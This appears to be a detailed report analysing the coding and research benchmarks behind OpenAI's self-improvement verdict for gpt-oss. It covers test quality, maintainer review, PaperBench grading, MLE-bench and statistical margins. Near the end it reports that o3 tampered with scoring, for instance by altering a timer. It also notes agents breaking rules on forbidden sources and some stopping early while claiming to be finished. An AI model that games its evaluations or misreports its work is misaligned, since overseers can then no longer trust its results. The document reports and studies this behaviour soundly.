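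The second audit found that some tests check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. The first audit had no separate category for this fault. The human engineers reported it more often than any other, in 9.4% of the benchmark. OpenAI attributed much of the trouble to the use of pull requests as the source of the tasks. Programmers write the tests in a pull request to confirm one specific change, not to judge every possible solution fairly.

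### Would the maintainers accept the patch?

Even a fair and uncontaminated test checks only how code behaves. Project maintainers also care whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions, and comes with documentation and its own tests.

METR's *Research Update* (2025), which came out a week after gpt-oss, examined this gap on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, attempted them in a basic scaffold and passed the human developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff closely read 15 of the patches, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge.

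All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one had a faulty core function even though it had passed the tests. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to bring a passing patch up to standard, about a third of the time the original developer had spent on the whole job. Four patches are a very small sample, and METR's staff do not maintain these projects. Both projects also have unusually strict standards. A research team that wants to run a quick experiment might be satisfied with code that these projects would reject.

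METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) is much stronger evidence, and it concerns SWE-bench Verified itself. METR had four active maintainers of three projects in the benchmark review 296 patches by five AI models, without telling them whether a person or an AI wrote each patch they saw. METR asked them to overlook missing tests because the models had not been told to write any.

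Maintainers disagree with one another, so METR also mixed in 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had all accepted years before. The reviewers accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure. For example, if reviewers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is 34 divided by 68, or 50%.

After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models' scores were about 24 percentage points lower on average when maintainers did the grading. Objections to style explain only part of the gap, because some of the rejected patches broke other code or did not properly fix the problem. METR also tried a more lenient standard, passing any patch that the reviewer thought was more than 80% of the way to acceptable. Scores were again about half of those from the automatic tests.

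METR did not include gpt-oss in its study. If the results for the five models it did study applied to gpt-oss-120b, maintainers would accept roughly 30% to 40% of that model's attempts, compared with the 62.4% that passed the tests. This is a loose extrapolation, but there is no obvious reason to expect gpt-oss to do better than those five. GPT-5, the only OpenAI model among them, had substantially worse code quality than the Anthropic models.

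METR cautions against treating this as a limit on what the models can do. The models got one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer usually reads the reviewer's comments and tries again. Better instructions might also remove many of the complaints about quality, and the reviewers lacked the automatic checks they normally rely on. The finding instead affects how to interpret a score, since a model that passes 62% of the tasks has not necessarily finished 62% of the work.

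The study also provides a small check on OpenAI's claim that the tests reject good solutions. METR showed the maintainers 31 failed patches covering 27 issues, and they would have accepted a patch for only one of those issues. This result is compatible with OpenAI's audit, which found flaws in at least 16% of the benchmark, because an unfair test often fails a patch that is bad for other reasons too. METR's three projects also don't include Django, SymPy or pylint, the sources of OpenAI's examples of faulty tests. Still, METR's result suggests that repairing every unfair test would let fewer additional acceptable patches pass than OpenAI's audit implies.

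### Problems that someone else has defined

In both benchmarks, a person has noticed a problem, decided it is worth solving and described it before the model starts work. When the task is a GitHub issue, the model still has to find the cause. In OpenAI PRs, the model has less to work out, because the prompt describes the changes to make. The employee who wrote the original pull request may have spent days working out that these were the right changes, which the model doesn't have to do.

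The tasks are also small, at least on the public benchmark. In METR's sample from SWE-bench Verified, the human solutions changed about 17 lines of code on average. The harder tasks in METR's 2025 study averaged more than 500 lines.

OpenAI has since added an evaluation of diagnosis, OpenAI-Proof Q&A. It gives a model the code, logs and results from 20 real problems that each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day, and asks it to find the cause. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the highest score as of March 2026 was 8.33%, when the best models were solving about 80% of SWE-bench Verified. The OpenAI problems are also much harder, so the gap doesn't measure diagnostic skill alone. But diagnosis is a large part of a research engineer's work, and neither coding benchmark in the gpt-oss card would show that a model can't diagnose problems on this scale.

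### The two tests after gpt-oss

OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified as evidence about self-improvement before it publicly renounced the benchmark. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the December 2025 card for GPT-5.2, lists four self-improvement evaluations: OpenAI PRs, MLE-bench, PaperBench and OpenAI-Proof Q&A. Of the hidden-test coding benchmarks in the gpt-oss card, only OpenAI PRs remained. Its description is unchanged and still names ChatGPT agent as the system that edits the code, so the puzzling reference to that product in the gpt-oss card was probably boilerplate.

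GPT-5.2 scored higher on OpenAI PRs than any earlier model. As with gpt-oss, OpenAI shows the scores in a chart and states only the ranking in the text.

In March 2026 the list for GPT-5.4 no longer included OpenAI PRs. OpenAI instead reported on "Monorepo-Bench", which has models reproduce changes "in a large internal repository". OpenAI describes the procedure in almost the same words as it used for the older test. An agent with command-line tools starts with the code from before the change and a human-written prompt, and its work must pass all the hidden tests. OpenAI does not explain whether it renamed the old test, enlarged it or built a new one, so scores on the two may not be comparable. GPT-5.4 did slightly better than the models OpenAI compared it with, but the card's text again gives no figure.

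Even without numbers, these later results support the verdict on gpt-oss better than anything in its own card's account of the test. GPT-5.2 had the best score yet on OpenAI PRs, and OpenAI still reported that it did not meet the High thresholds. If OpenAI was using the same tasks and had not raised its unpublished threshold since August, then gpt-oss, which had scored below GPT-5.2, was under the threshold too.

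## Research tasks: replicating papers and entering machine-learning competitions

A research engineer at an AI laboratory also has to set up experiments, run them for hours or days, and work out why the results look wrong. Of the three evaluations in the gpt-oss card, only PaperBench clearly requires this kind of work. The model has to replicate the results of published machine-learning papers with code it writes itself. In MLE-bench, which OpenAI did not include in the card, a model enters old data-science competitions and testers compare its results with the human entrants'.

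### How PaperBench works

PaperBench is the work of a team at OpenAI. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *PaperBench*, used 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), all of which the conference had singled out as Spotlight or Oral papers. They estimated that replicating one takes a human expert several days at least. An attempt by a model runs like this:

1. The model receives the paper and an addendum, in which the paper's authors clear up ambiguities and mark some parts as out of scope.
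2. It works on a machine with one Nvidia A10 graphics processor. It can use the internet, but not the authors' own code or anyone else's replication.
3. It produces a folder of code with a script, reproduce.sh, that runs all the experiments.
4. Testers copy the folder to a fresh machine and run the script, so that they can tell real results from numbers the model merely typed into a file.
5. A second language model grades the code and its output against a rubric that the first model never saw.

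Starace and colleagues found 10 cases in 646 runs where agents broke the rule about forbidden sources, and they gave each a score of zero.

Each rubric took several weeks to write, with help from one of the paper's authors. A rubric starts with the broad requirement that the model has reproduced the paper's main contributions, then divides it into smaller and smaller requirements until an expert who knows the paper could check each one in under 15 minutes. For example, one item for a reinforcement-learning paper is that the code sorts rewards into 32 bins using a particular formula. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 of these final items, from 69 for one paper to 1,963 for another.

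Each item is one of three types. The 3,674 code items check whether the code looks like a correct implementation. The 4,076 execution items check whether a given step ran when testers started the script. The 566 result items check whether the outcome agrees with the paper. A model that satisfied every result item would have replicated the paper by definition, so the other two types exist to give partial credit. Without partial credit, almost every model in the original study would have scored close to zero.

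### A worked score

The judge marks every item as pass or fail. Each item has a weight reflecting its importance relative to the other items in its branch. A branch's score is the weighted average of the scores below it, and this applies at every level up to the top of the tree.

Suppose a paper proposes a faster way to train an image classifier. This invented rubric has three branches and seven items:

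| Branch (weight) | Item (weight) | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Code (2) | New training method written (2) | Pass |
| Code (2) | Standard method written, for comparison (1) | Pass |
| Code (2) | Accuracy measurement written (1) | Fail |
| Execution (1) | Training with the new method finished (1) | Pass |
| Execution (1) | Training with the standard method finished (1) | Fail |
| Results (2) | New method is faster (1) | Fail |
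| Results (2) | Accuracy is unchanged (1) | Fail |

The code branch scores (2 + 1 + 0) / 4, or 0.75. The execution branch scores 0.5 and the results branch scores 0. The whole attempt scores (2 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0) / 5, or 40%, although it has confirmed none of the paper's claims.

Actual attempts in 2025 looked much like this. When Starace and colleagues separated the scores by type, OpenAI's o1, in its better scaffold, got 43.3% on code items, 4.5% on execution items and 0.0% on result items. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had the best overall score in the main experiment (21.0%), got 35.4%, 1.8% and 0.7%. A PaperBench score in that range therefore mostly measures how much plausible research code a model can write, and shows little about whether the model can get an experiment to work.

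### The judge and its errors

Grading one attempt by hand took tens of hours in early trials, so Starace and colleagues used o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, as the judge. For each requirement, the model receives the paper, the requirement and the most relevant files, and grades the attempt as pass or fail. Grading a paper this way cost about $66, compared with the team's estimate of $1,200 for 12 hours of an expert's work.

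To test the judge, the team graded attempts at five papers by hand and compared its marks with theirs. The judge agreed with the human graders on 83% of items. Its F1 score was also 0.83, while random marking would have scored 0.49. F1 combines the share of passed items that deserved to pass with the share of deserving items that the judge passed.

The judge was best on result items (0.94) and worst on code items (0.72), where models earn most of their points. It is evidently not lenient, because several models averaged under 5%. Code that looks right but isn't is harder to grade, and strong models produce more of it. The team wrote the test attempts from scratch or adapted them from the authors' code, so the tests don't measure how well the judge grades work by an agent trying to impress it. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out loopholes and that the judge is less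 accurate than a human expert.

### How well people did

Eight people with, or studying for, a PhD in machine learning tried to replicate four of the papers, with three separate attempts at each. They worked part-time over four weeks, and only the best attempt at each paper continued after the first week. On three of the papers, the best human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1.

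The comparison is a little unfair to o1, because the human score is the best of three attempts and o1's is an average over repeated runs. The participants could also use AI assistants such as ChatGPT, so the baseline measures experts aided by the chatbots of the time. o1 was ahead at first but hardly improved after the first hour. The PhD students started slowly, perhaps because they were reading the paper, and overtook o1 after about a day, so a short time limit would have made o1 look better than them.

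People also found the results hard to match. Their best attempts scored 72.4% on code items, 20.4% on execution items and 8.9% on result items. A strong engineer with 48 hours of working time and one modest graphics processor would probably not get near 100% overall, so a low overall score doesn't by itself show that a model is a poor research engineer.

OpenAI left these scores out of the gpt-oss card, although they are the only human scores it had published for any of the card's three self-improvement tests. They would have given readers some sense of scale, but they come from PhD students rather than mid-career engineers, and three papers are a small sample.

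### The version used for gpt-oss

OpenAI tested the gpt-oss models on ten of the 20 PaperBench papers. Each of the ten needs less than 10 GB of external data. The models worked at high reasoning effort without browsing. OpenAI calls the measure pass@1, but PaperBench gives partial credit, so the figure is presumably the average score from single attempts.

OpenAI shows the result only in a chart. Neither the text of the card nor that of OpenAI's web version gives a value for gpt-oss-120b or gpt-oss-20b. The only relevant statement is that o3 and o4-mini scored highest on every self-improvement benchmark, so gpt-oss scored below them by an unstated amount.

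A score would still have been hard to interpret, because it depends heavily on which ten papers OpenAI used, and OpenAI does not name them. In the original study, o1 in its better scaffold averaged 24.4% over all 20 papers, 32.8% on the ten where it did best, and 16.1% on the other ten. OpenAI chose its ten by the size of their data, so they are unlikely to be exactly the best or worst ten, but a score on them can't be compared with the 21.0% or 41.4% from the original paper.

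OpenAI also doesn't state the scaffold or the time limit. Starace and colleagues found that most models stopped early, often saying they had finished. When the researchers removed the option to stop and told the models to take one step at a time, o1 rose from 13.2% to 24.4%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 21.0% to 16.1%. A scaffold that suited o3 better than gpt-oss could therefore account for much of any gap between their scores. This uncertainty weakens the PaperBench evidence more than any flaw in the rubrics does.

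Memorised solutions are a smaller concern. Almost all the papers have public code, and some of it was probably online before gpt-oss's training data cutoff. But as with SWE-bench Verified, any help from memory would raise the model's scores, so a finding that it was below High would be even safer.

Outside OpenAI, gpt-oss has been tested on *CORE-Bench*, a benchmark in which an agent must reproduce a paper's results using the paper's own code. *GPT-OSS-120B (August 2025)*, on the Princeton-hosted HAL leaderboard, lists scores of 11.11% and 8.89% on the hard version for the larger model with two different agent scaffolds. CORE-Bench is scored differently from PaperBench, so these figures can't be converted into a PaperBench score. They do suggest that in these scaffolds the model often failed to get existing research code to produce the right results. Because both scores were low, a single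 bad scaffold is less likely to be the cause.

### How MLE-bench works

On the website Kaggle, companies and researchers post a dataset and a prediction problem, and teams compete to make the most accurate predictions. In one contest, teams predicted how mRNA vaccine molecules degrade. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury et al., 2024) turned 75 finished Kaggle competitions into a benchmark. Most of the MLE-bench team worked at OpenAI, and several later worked on PaperBench.

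They started with 5,673 competitions, dropped those run by Kaggle's community members, and screened the remaining 586 by hand for relevance to modern machine-learning engineering. They judged that, excluding the time to train models, an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution in under two hours for 22 of the final 75 competitions, in two to ten hours for 38, and in more than ten hours for 15.

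An agent gets the description, the data and a machine with one A10 graphics processor, and has 24 hours to submit a file of predictions. It can check whether its file is in a valid format, but it doesn't learn its score. It must train a model to make the predictions and may not fill in answers from its own knowledge. Software compares its code with popular public solutions and disqualifies close copies.

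A program grades each entry without a judge, using the original competition's accuracy measure. Chan and colleagues then look up where that score would have placed on the final human leaderboard. Under Kaggle's own medal thresholds, the top 10% win at least bronze in competitions with 1,000 or more teams, the top 100 in those with 250 to 999, and the top 40% in smaller ones. For example, an entry that would have come 80th out of 500 teams earns bronze. The benchmark's main score is the percentage of attempts that win any medal.

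In the best original result, OpenAI's o1-preview won a medal in 16.9% of competitions using AIDE, a scaffold designed for Kaggle competitions. AIDE has the model write a solution, tests it, and repeatedly prompts the model for improvements in a branching search until time runs out. With eight attempts at each competition, o1-preview won a medal in 34.1% of them.

A score of 100% is too much to expect of a good engineer, because only nine people have ever won medals in 75 different Kaggle competitions. The medal thresholds allow a rough comparison with human teams. At least the top 10% of teams win a medal at every size of competition, so a team picked at random has at least a 10% chance, and in some competitions the chance is much higher. So 16.9% was not far from what an ordinary team would manage.

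However, o1-preview beat the median human entry in only 29.4% of competitions, while an ordinary team would do so about half the time. Its results were either good enough for a medal or quite poor, partly because 17% of its attempts produced no valid submission. Many Kaggle entrants are also hobbyists, and they competed with the tools available at the time, but they often had weeks to work, while the agents had 24 hours.

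### Why 16.9% and 9% are not comparable

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published two days after the gpt-oss card, reports MLE-bench results on 30 of the 75 competitions. ChatGPT agent had the highest score, 9%. That is about half the score of OpenAI's best model ten months earlier, but it is unlikely that the company's models had become that much worse at machine-learning engineering.

The two scores come from different competitions. OpenAI chose 30 that it found interesting and diverse from those with under 50 GB of data and a ten-hour limit. It did not explain whether the limit refers to human work or computing time. With 30 competitions, one extra medal in a single run adds 3.3 percentage points, so a score of 9% means fewer than three medals on average.

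The scaffold is probably the larger difference. o1-preview had one made for this kind of contest, and OpenAI does not describe a comparable one for ChatGPT agent. Chan and colleagues tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, in three scaffolds. It won medals in 8.7% of competitions with AIDE, 4.4% with a general-purpose scaffold called OpenHands, and 0.8% with another called MLAB. The two general scaffolds often ended their runs early, sometimes within minutes. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) also found dramatic differences between scaffolds running the same model, this time with newer models.

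OpenAI's low figure therefore may not show what ChatGPT agent could do with good support. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, a commentary on that product's safety testing, called OpenAI's elicitation for AI research dubious and said it was very unclear what results would have worried the company. The second complaint seems right for MLE-bench in particular, because OpenAI has never published the medal rate that would indicate High capability.

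### What the gpt-oss verdict lacked

OpenAI does not mention gpt-oss in the text of the GPT-5 card's self-improvement section. The MLE-bench scores are in charts, and the text states only the highest, ChatGPT agent's 9%. If the charts include gpt-oss, it scored at most 9%. Otherwise, OpenAI has published no result for gpt-oss on this benchmark.

OpenAI reported six self-improvement evaluations for GPT-5 and three for gpt-oss in the same week. MLE-bench would have added a task with no fixed correct answer, which the three lacked. In PaperBench a model works towards results that a paper already reports, and in the coding tests towards a change that somebody already made. In MLE-bench's Kaggle competitions a model can always make its predictions more accurate, so it has to decide what to try next and when further improvement no longer justifies the time, as engineers do when they tune a training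 run. MLE-bench would also have provided a comparison with people and a score that doesn't depend on another model's judgment.

A gpt-oss score probably wouldn't have changed the verdict. OpenAI did not rate ChatGPT agent or GPT-5 as High for self-improvement, and a gpt-oss score at or below theirs would have supported the same conclusion. To change it, gpt-oss would have had to beat larger and newer models at sustained work, and none of its other results suggest that it could. But the best score was 9%, so most models in the comparison must have scored close to zero, and a benchmark is poor at distinguishing a weak model from a badly supported one when scores are that low.

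### What the two benchmarks capture

Both tests reveal failures that don't show up in short coding tasks. In MLE-bench, agents ran commands that used up the machine's memory or disk, which ended their runs. They rarely considered how long their code would take. When Chan and colleagues gave GPT-4o a second graphics processor, they found no sign in the logs they read that the model tried to use it. Its medal rate was about the same with no graphics processor (9.1%), one (8.7%) or two (10.2%).

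With 100 hours instead of 24, GPT-4o's medal rate rose only to 11.8%. o1 showed a similar pattern in PaperBench, where it quickly wrote a lot of code and then stopped making progress. Starace and colleagues concluded that the models could write detailed plans but failed to carry them out. These results are direct evidence about how models handle long tasks, which SWE-bench Verified provides very little of because most of its tasks are short fixes.

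Chan and colleagues also made a better attempt than most benchmark designers to rule out memorised answers. They rewrote all 75 descriptions to make the competitions hard to recognise, and GPT-4o's score barely changed, from 8.5% to 8.4%. They also found no link between how familiar GPT-4o was with a competition's web pages and how well it did. These results may not hold for gpt-oss or later models, but they make the original scores more believable.

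### What they leave out

As in the coding benchmarks, people have made the hardest decisions before the model starts. In PaperBench, each paper's authors chose the question and decided what would count as an answer, and a conference committee accepted the paper. The model can't see the rubric, so it has to infer which results matter most, but that is much easier than recognising an important result that nobody has written up.

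Chan and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in MLE-bench. Kaggle competitions come with a clear problem, clean data and a number to improve, whereas in real AI research "figuring out the dataset and metrics is part of the problem". *FML-bench* (2025) adds that MLE-bench's emphasis on data pipelines and submission format may draw attention away from understanding machine learning. Starace and colleagues describe many Kaggle competitions as dated and fairly simple. The last two criticisms come from people promoting other benchmarks, but the way the competitions work supports them.

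The benchmarks differ even more from a laboratory's work in how much computing they use. One complete run of MLE-bench takes 1,800 GPU-hours, and OpenAI used more than 1,000 times as many, on faster chips, to train gpt-oss-120b alone. PaperBench excludes any paper that needed training across several machines, and the scripts that agents wrote for it ran for an average of five and a half minutes. Neither benchmark tests whether a model can keep a training run going on thousands of processors, or decide which of two expensive experiments to run when there is money for only one.

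The selection of papers also makes PaperBench less representative of the work that OpenAI's researchers do. The team excluded papers if at least three-quarters of the authors had affiliations that made cooperation unlikely, such as commercial laboratories. It also excluded papers that depend on closed models. Of the 42 authors it then approached, 20 agreed to help. The remaining papers are good academic research that can run on one machine. A model could be excellent at replicating them but of limited use in a large laboratory, or poor at replicating them but useful to a laboratory whose staff mainly need help with routine engineering.

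The High threshold describes an assistant to researchers, which doesn't need to choose the research question. PaperBench is a fairly good match for that threshold, since a researcher might well ask an engineer to get a paper's method working. Choosing the question matters much more for the Critical threshold, where AI research runs without people.

### Later work on both benchmarks

OpenAI kept using the reduced versions. The contents list of its card for GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding model, includes PaperBench with ten papers and MLE-bench with 30 competitions, and each test's name now includes its number.

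Other researchers have often used a lighter version of PaperBench, so a score reported under that name may not come from the full test. Starace and colleagues released the lighter version, PaperBench Code-Dev, for people who could not afford the full test, which cost about $8,000 per run for o1 before grading. Code-Dev grades only the code items and never runs the code, so its scores cannot show whether a model can replicate research. o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev and 24.4% on the full benchmark, and its results on the two were only weakly correlated (0.48, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) used a still smaller selection from Code-Dev and stopped its agents after an hour.

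Poor reporting is widespread in this field. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) was written out of frustration at finding different scores for the same model on the same benchmark, with no way to tell why. It rated how fully eight papers on agent benchmarks described their tests, and the average was 0.38 out of 1. None of the eight gave the cost of running the models, and none fully specified the software environment. OpenAI's brief account of PaperBench in the gpt-oss card is normal by that standard, but this does little to excuse it in a document about safety.

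Critics in 2026 have also questioned what replication can show. *NatureBench* (2026) groups PaperBench with tests that have agents recover known findings. In its own tasks, people still choose the problems, which come from papers in *Nature* and related journals, but the agent has to solve them independently and try to match or beat each paper's best result. An agent can therefore do better than the original researchers, which is impossible in PaperBench because a perfect score there means agreeing with them.

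The most useful follow-up to MLE-bench is *BuggyMLE*, by Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026). They write that many machine-learning engineering benchmarks are now largely saturated, with leading models regularly beating the human reference solutions. They also object that these tests mostly grade a single file of code, while working engineers inherit projects with many connected files.

To fix this, they built multi-file projects for the 22 tasks in MLE-bench Lite, a smaller set from the original benchmark, and had an AI agent plant bugs in them. The model being tested gets a broken project and a command line, and has to find and repair the bugs without a list of them. The graders check both the code and whether the model that the project trains performs well again. With one bug per project, the best of 14 models solved 95% of tasks. In the hardest tier, with about 50 bugs, the best solved 9%.

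The fall from 95% to 9% could come almost entirely from small chances of failure compounding, without the individual bugs getting any harder. If a model must repair every bug to solve a task, and has a 95% chance with each one independently, it has about an 8% chance of repairing all 50. Real projects rarely contain 50 planted faults at once, but long research jobs do depend on getting many steps right in a row, so the hardest tier probably measures something that matters.

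Wu and colleagues also compared eight public coding benchmarks to learn what makes a benchmark hard. The size and spread of the required change predicted models' success better than the size of the codebase did. This supports the idea that SWE-bench Verified, where the human fixes are short, was an easy test of engineering from the start, and that PaperBench was a more serious test because models had to write a whole codebase.

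One of their findings is directly relevant to open-weight models. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with less than half as many parameters as gpt-oss-20b, on bug-repair tasks from 200 other machine-learning projects, and it then rivaled leading models on their benchmark. The training also helped with ordinary software, raising the model's score on SWE-bench Lite, another subset of SWE-bench, from 24% to 33%.

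## How gpt-oss compared with OpenAI's closed reasoning models

OpenAI has not published the score that would have indicated High capability on any of the three benchmarks. The public case that gpt-oss was below High therefore depends mostly on comparing it with o3 and o4-mini, two closed models that OpenAI had already placed below High.

### The published scores

OpenAI gave more figures for the closed models than for gpt-oss. The pull-request and PaperBench scores for o3 and o4-mini come from OpenAI's April 2025 system card for those models. The SWE-bench Verified scores come from a chart of coding results that OpenAI published with the gpt-oss card in August.

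| Test and version | Source | o3 | o4-mini | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, presumably 477 tasks | Coding chart, August 2025 | 69.1% | 68.1% | 62.4% | 60.7% |
| OpenAI PRs, April run | o3 and o4-mini card, April 2025 | 44% | 39% | Not included | Not included |
| OpenAI PRs, run for gpt-oss | gpt-oss card, August 2025 | No figure in text | No figure in text | 2 points below o4-mini | 2 points below o4-mini |
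| PaperBench, apparently all 20 papers | o3 and o4-mini card, April 2025 | 18% | 24% | Not included | Not included |
| PaperBench, 10 papers | gpt-oss card, August 2025 | No figure in text | No figure in text | Below o3 and o4-mini | Below o3 and o4-mini |

The table omits gpt-5-thinking, the main reasoning model in GPT-5, because OpenAI launched it two days after gpt-oss and did not include it in the comparison.

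A reasonable guess is that gpt-oss scored 37% on OpenAI's pull requests, two points below o4-mini's 39%, but this assumes that o4-mini still scored 39% in August. OpenAI may have rerun o4-mini with other tools or a revised set of tasks. In April, OpenAI disclosed that it had fixed incorrect grading on a minority of the tasks, and estimated that the fix might add one to five points to older models' scores. A correction of that size could be larger than the gap between o4-mini and gpt-oss.

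The PaperBench scores for o3 and o4-mini in the August chart can't even be guessed. OpenAI tested gpt-oss on ten papers, but the April card doesn't mention a reduced set. OpenAI probably reran o3 and o4-mini on the same ten, since comparing gpt-oss with scores from different papers would have made little sense. So the bars in the August chart are unlikely to be 18% and 24%.

### Do OpenAI's statements fit together?

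In the gpt-oss card, OpenAI says that o3 and o4-mini are still the best models on every self-improvement benchmark, but also that all models performed similarly on SWE-bench Verified and that gpt-oss was only two points behind o4-mini on pull requests. These claims are consistent if "best" refers to the models' ranking and "similarly" to the size of the gaps. The four models in the table are within 8.4 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified, which is a loose use of "similarly", though the older o3-mini scored much lower, at 49.3%.

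gpt-oss-120b beat o3-mini by 13 points, so OpenAI can't have meant that gpt-oss was no improvement on any earlier model when it wrote that the gpt-oss models showed no improved performance. It must have meant no improvement on the best models it already had.

OpenAI puts o4-mini one point above o3 on SWE-bench Verified in the card's self-improvement chart, but one point below it in the coding chart. Either the two charts come from different runs, or somebody swapped the names. One point is fewer than five tasks, so a rerun could easily reverse the order. If there were two runs, the gpt-oss scores behind the safety verdict may not be exactly 62.4% and 60.7% either.

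The version of a model affects its score about as much as the run does. The best SWE-bench score OpenAI reported in April was 71%, from a version of o3 it had trained not to refuse requests. That is two percentage points above the o3 score in the August chart.

### How much of the gap could be chance?

A benchmark is a sample of the tasks a model might face, and a different sample would have produced a somewhat different score. For a pass-or-fail test with *n* independent tasks and a score of *p*, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

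1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For gpt-oss-120b on SWE-bench Verified, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.624 × 0.376, or 0.2346. Dividing by 477 and taking the square root gives 0.0222, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.043. The margin is about four points either way, so the model's underlying success rate on tasks like these is probably between 58% and 67%.

A difference between two models is less certain than either score, because both scores contain error:

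1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) / *n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) / *n*)

This gives a margin of about six points for comparing gpt-oss-120b with either closed model. o3 leads by 6.7 points, just outside the margin, and o4-mini leads by 5.7 points, just inside it.

That calculation is too pessimistic because it treats the models as if they attempted separate samples of tasks. They attempted the same tasks, and a task that both models solve, or both fail, gives no information about which is better. If gpt-oss-120b and o3 had different results on a fifth of the tasks, the margin of error on the difference between their scores would be about four points, and chance would be unlikely to explain either lead. The one-fifth figure is an assumption, because OpenAI has not published results for individual tasks.

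The two-point gap on pull requests is another matter. If the scores were 39% and 37%, their average is 38%, and *p*(1 − *p*) is about 0.236. For the margin on the difference to shrink to two points, the number of tasks has to satisfy:

1.96 × √(2 × 0.236 / *n*) = 0.02

Detecting a real two-point gap about half the time would take roughly 4,500 independent tasks per model, and detecting it 80% of the time would take about 9,200. Giving both models the same tasks greatly reduces the number needed, but if they disagreed on a fifth of them, a test with about a 50% chance of detecting the gap would still need about 1,900.

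The number of pull requests is not public, but it is probably not in the thousands, because people had to write every prompt and hidden test. If there were 100 tasks and the models were scored on separate samples, the margin of error on the difference between their scores would be about 13 points. OpenAI's remark is therefore decent evidence that gpt-oss was somewhere near o4-mini on this test, but almost no evidence about which model was better.

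A score averaged over ten papers is far less precise than one based on 477 bug fixes. PaperBench awards partial credit, so its margin of error depends on how much a model's score varies from paper to paper. If o1's scores in the original study roughly followed a bell curve, the gap between its best ten papers and the other ten implies a standard deviation of about 10 points. The margin of error on a ten-paper average is then about seven points either way, which is a third of the score for a model scoring around 20%. Even the six-point gap between o4-mini and o3 in April, apparently measured on 20 papers, could be partly luck.

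In their biology and hacking tests, Wallace and colleagues also found it hard to tell whether two models were comparable, because some confidence intervals were several points wide.

### From o3's rating to a verdict on gpt-oss

The comparison does support an argument for OpenAI's conclusion:

1. o3 is below High for self-improvement.
2. gpt-oss-120b is no better than o3 at the work that High describes.
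3. So gpt-oss-120b is below High as well.

This comparison is more convincing than just stating that gpt-oss fell short of unpublished thresholds. OpenAI reported that its Safety Advisory Group had reviewed o3's results and determined that the model was below High in all three Tracked Categories, including self-improvement. The comparison in effect relies on that determination, and the gpt-oss card doesn't include one for gpt-oss.

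Chance errors also barely weaken the argument, which only requires that gpt-oss not be much better than o3. On SWE-bench Verified, gpt-oss-120b would still be slightly behind o3 at the end of the six-point margin most favourable to gpt-oss. The margin is wider on the pull-request test. If gpt-oss scored 37% on 100 tasks, its seven-point gap to o3 has a margin of about 14 points, so it could actually be seven points ahead. It would then complete about half of the changes, which is still close to o3's result.

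Wallace and colleagues warn that if models are judged by comparison, developers could release a series of open models, each only slightly better than the last, and reach High or Critical without any single step looking large. They therefore want developers to consider absolute risk too. OpenAI avoided this problem with gpt-oss by comparing it with a stronger model that had been judged on its own results. The same reasoning would be much weaker if a future open model were compared with a closed model that had itself been cleared by comparison.

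### Was o3 really below High?

OpenAI explained its reasoning more fully for o3 and o4-mini in April than it did for gpt-oss. It accepted that the two models could do well-specified coding tasks well, as their SWE-bench Verified results showed, but it considered such tasks much simpler than the work of a competent autonomous research assistant. The models did poorly on more realistic or open-ended tests, which suggested to OpenAI that they lacked the capabilities needed for High.

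It had results from five evaluations, including the two missing from the gpt-oss card. One used 97 multiple-choice questions and 18 coding problems from OpenAI's interviews for research engineers. Both models were nearly perfect on the coding problems. OpenAI gave this little weight because an interview problem takes about an hour, while a real machine-learning research project takes from a month to more than a year.

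o3 did worse on the harder tests. It failed 56% of the pull requests, although each came with a description of the change to make. It scored 18% on PaperBench, less than half of the PhD students' 41.4%, though the comparison is loose because o3 and the students weren't tested on the same set of papers.

METR, an outside evaluator, had 15 days to test early versions of o3 and o4-mini. According to OpenAI's summary, METR estimated that o3 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people about an hour and a half, and that o4-mini had the same chance on tasks that take about an hour and a quarter. Both results were better than any other public model's and above METR's own projections, but tasks of that length are short by the standards of a research engineer's work.

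METR also caught o3 cheating in roughly 1% of its attempts. In 5 of 24 attempts at a task to speed up a computation on a graphics processor, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring, for instance by altering the timer to record an implausibly short time. METR counted successful cheating as failure. A researcher who had to check an assistant's measurements for tampering would lose some of the time the assistant saved.

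OpenAI's reasoning has weak points. An assistant doesn't have to be autonomous to have the impact that the High threshold describes. A model that finishes 44% of its assigned changes in minutes might be quite useful to a researcher who can quickly discard the failures. OpenAI also had no published human score on the pull requests, and it warned that some of its results probably understated what the models could do.

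OpenAI had good reason for that warning. SWE-Lancer, the freelance programming benchmark, includes tasks in which a model must choose the best of several proposed fixes. o4-mini did badly on these, and in April OpenAI said this was because the model often misidentified the cause of the bug. In July OpenAI corrected faults in the benchmark and updated the results. o4-mini's low scores were at least partly due to formatting. In the web version of the card, OpenAI now explains that the o4-mini models did not follow the required answer format, and that further elicitation might raise their scores.

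(OpenAI posted that update on 28 July, eight days before it released gpt-oss. It therefore had corrected SWE-Lancer scores for o3 and o4-mini to set beside any gpt-oss result.)

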